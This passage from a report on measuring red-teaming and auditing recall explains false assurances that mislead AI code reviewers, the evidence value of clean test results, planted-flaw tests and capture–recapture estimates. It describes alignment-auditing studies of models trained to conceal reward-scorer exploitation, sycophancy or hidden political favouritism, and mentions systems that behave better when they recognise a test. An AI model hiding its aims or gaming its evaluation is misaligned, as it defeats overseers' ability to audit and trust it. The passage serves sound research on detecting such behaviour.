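One reason for wrongful rejections may be that AI reviewers trust claims of safety too readily. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, asked language models to look for flaws in C and C++ functions, and added notes that appeared to come from a code analyser. When a note falsely stated that a missing safety check was present, the models' detection rate for real flaws fell by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms about repaired code never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models looked for the check and found it. Telling the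 models to be more careful did not reliably help. Verifying each note in a separate step raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points, but another model's gain was smaller and not statistically significant.

Automated triage can make a noisy search practical, but owners cannot know how many real flaws it rejects unless someone checks the rejected reports. They can estimate the number by having people read a random sample. If the software rejects 9,000 reports and staff find two real flaws in a sample of 100, the best estimate is that it has rejected about 180 real reports, although anything from about 20 to 630 is plausible.

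### Repair and assurance

Owners use red-teaming either to find flaws to repair or to support a claim that a system is safe to release. For repairs, every real finding is useful, even if the pipeline missed a hundred others. A safety claim depends on the flaws that nobody found, which precision does not measure. If a system has 200 flaws and a pipeline reports only one of them, with no false findings, its precision is 100%. If the pipeline reports nothing, its precision is undefined because it is zero divided by zero.

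Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a formula for what a result of "no findings" is worth. Let q₁ be the chance that a test campaign finds a failure if the system is unsafe, and q₀ the chance that it does so if the system is acceptably safe. After n independent campaigns with no findings:

new odds that the system is unsafe = old odds × [(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

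Suppose the odds are even before testing. The table shows the effect of one campaign with no findings, using invented rates.

| Chance of a finding if unsafe (q₁) | Chance of a finding if safe (q₀) | Chance the system is unsafe after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 10% |
| 20% | 10% | 47% |
| 90% | 90% | 50% |

A clean result from the weak campaign in the second row is almost no evidence that a system is safe. A clean result from the campaign in the third row is no evidence at all, because that campaign reports failures in safe and unsafe systems alike. False alarms therefore matter for safety claims too, but the relevant measure is how often a campaign raises one on a safe system, not precision, which also depends on how common real flaws are.

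The more harmful a mistake would be, the stronger the evidence must be. If releasing an unsafe system is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the owner should release only when the odds that it is unsafe are 1 to 100 or lower. Starting from even odds, the owner needs three clean campaigns of the kind in the first row to reach that threshold. Each must start afresh, with a different operator or random seed. An expert who sends 100 messages and adapts each one to the last reply has run only one campaign.

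Testers who do not know q₁ can still report an upper limit on the failure rate. If 520 independent prompts produce no failures, the failure rate for prompts of that kind is below 0.57% with 95% confidence. This limit does not rule out the rare failures discussed earlier or cover prompts unlike those in the test. To support a stronger claim, Kaur recommends measuring how often the method finds the problem in a positive control, a reference model known to have it. Kaur writes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report the detection rate. Even a published rate could be too optimistic if the system under test recognises the test and behaves better than the reference model did.

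### Planting flaws to measure recall

The simplest way to estimate recall is to plant flaws and count how many the pipeline finds. If the shop's engineers plant 20 and the pipeline finds 14, its estimated recall is 70%, with a plausible range of 46% to 88%. The estimate applies only to flaws like the planted ones. Noumi and colleagues explain that a pipeline's testing methods limit its recall. A pipeline that only reads source code will miss flaws that appear only when the program runs, however well it finds planted errors in the code.

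Researchers have applied the same idea to whole language models in alignment auditing, which looks for hidden or unintended aims in a model. In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues planted a flaw in a model by training it to pursue, and conceal, the objective of exploiting errors in the system that scored it during training. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four human teams that investigated the model discovered this objective. With only four teams, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 19% to 99%. A human team also cannot repeat the test once it knows the answer.

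AuditBench replaces the human teams with an AI investigator, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, that can repeat the test many times. Each of its 56 target models has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user or secretly favouring Russia's interests, and most of the models rarely admit to it. The investigator questions a model and then makes ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and the run counts as a success if any guess is right.

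| Investigator's tools | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and summaries from Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat and a tool that has the model continue many varied texts | 58.0% |

Petri is an open-source auditing agent that turns short instructions into long test conversations. The investigator received only Petri's summaries and still had to interpret them, so the 30.9% is not Petri's own detection rate. Petri ran with its standard instructions, which focus on high-stakes sabotage and were not written for these behaviours. Investigators that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those without them.

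The averages hide large differences between flaws. With chat alone, the investigator identified excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17. With Petri's summaries, it identified the first in 37 runs and the second in 41. The success rate also depended on how the researchers had planted and hidden the behaviour. It averaged 51.3% across tools for the easiest type of model and 22.2% for the hardest. A single recall figure could therefore greatly overstate how often a tool finds the flaw an owner fears most.

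These tests are much less informative about false alarms. Wrong guesses carry no penalty, and every model has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark cannot show how often the investigator would report a planted behaviour in a model that has none. Even with the best tool, the investigator identified an average of only 0.58 planted behaviours per ten guesses. Some of the other guesses may describe real quirks of the original model, but if none did, precision would be about 6%.

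Detection rates at this level do little to support a safety claim. Suppose an auditor finds 58% of hidden behaviours and never flags a clean model. If a model has a 50% chance of hiding a behaviour before the audit, a clean result lowers that chance only to 30%. At a detection rate of 35.5%, the chance falls only to 39%. Behaviours that arise by accident could also be harder to find than planted ones, because the narrow training used to plant a behaviour may leave clearer traces.

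### Estimating what two searches missed

Owners can estimate recall without planting anything if they run two independent searches and compare the results. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and see what share of the next catch has a mark.

Suppose one search finds 30 real flaws, another finds 20, and 12 appear on both lists. The second search found 12 of the first search's 30 flaws, or 40%. If it found 40% of all the flaws in the system, then its 20 findings imply a total of 20 / 0.4 = 50. In general:

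estimated total = (flaws in first search × flaws in second search) / flaws in both = (30 × 20) / 12 = 50

Together, the searches found 30 + 20 − 12 = 38 different flaws out of an estimated 50. About 12 therefore remain unfound, and the searches' combined recall is about 76%. With such small numbers, the total could plausibly be anywhere from about 42 to 69, which would leave between 4 and 31 flaws unfound.

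False findings can inflate the estimate. If ten of the first search's 30 findings were false and none of them matched the second list, only 20 would be real, and the correct estimate would be (20 × 20) / 12, or about 33. The estimate is also too high if staff fail to notice that two reports describe the same flaw, because the overlap then looks too small. Staff therefore need to verify and de-duplicate a noisy pipeline's findings before using them to estimate recall.

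Shared blind spots cause the opposite error. Suppose the system has 100 flaws, and both pipelines use a language model that can recognise only 50 of them. The first pipeline finds 60% of those 50 and the second finds 40%, independently of each other. On average they find 30 and 20 flaws, with an overlap of 12, as before. The formula again gives a total of 50, but 62 flaws remain unfound instead of 12, and the combined recall is 38% instead of 76%.

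This can happen even if the model has some chance of finding each flaw. If both pipelines tend to find the same easy flaws, their lists overlap more than independent lists would. An overlap of 16 instead of 12 would reduce the estimate to 37.5, and the owner would conclude that only three or four flaws were left. Sprague warns that bounty hunters who all use the same models share blind spots in this way. Chao1 estimates from repeated runs of one pipeline have the same limitation, and *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) treats its own as a minimum.

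Using a different model for the second search should help, since each model Cloudflare tried found a different share of the bugs. But models with similar training data may miss the same flaws, and Cloudflare publishes no recall figure. Human testers could make the two searches even more independent. If both pipelines use the same model, the 76% is best treated as an upper limit on recall.
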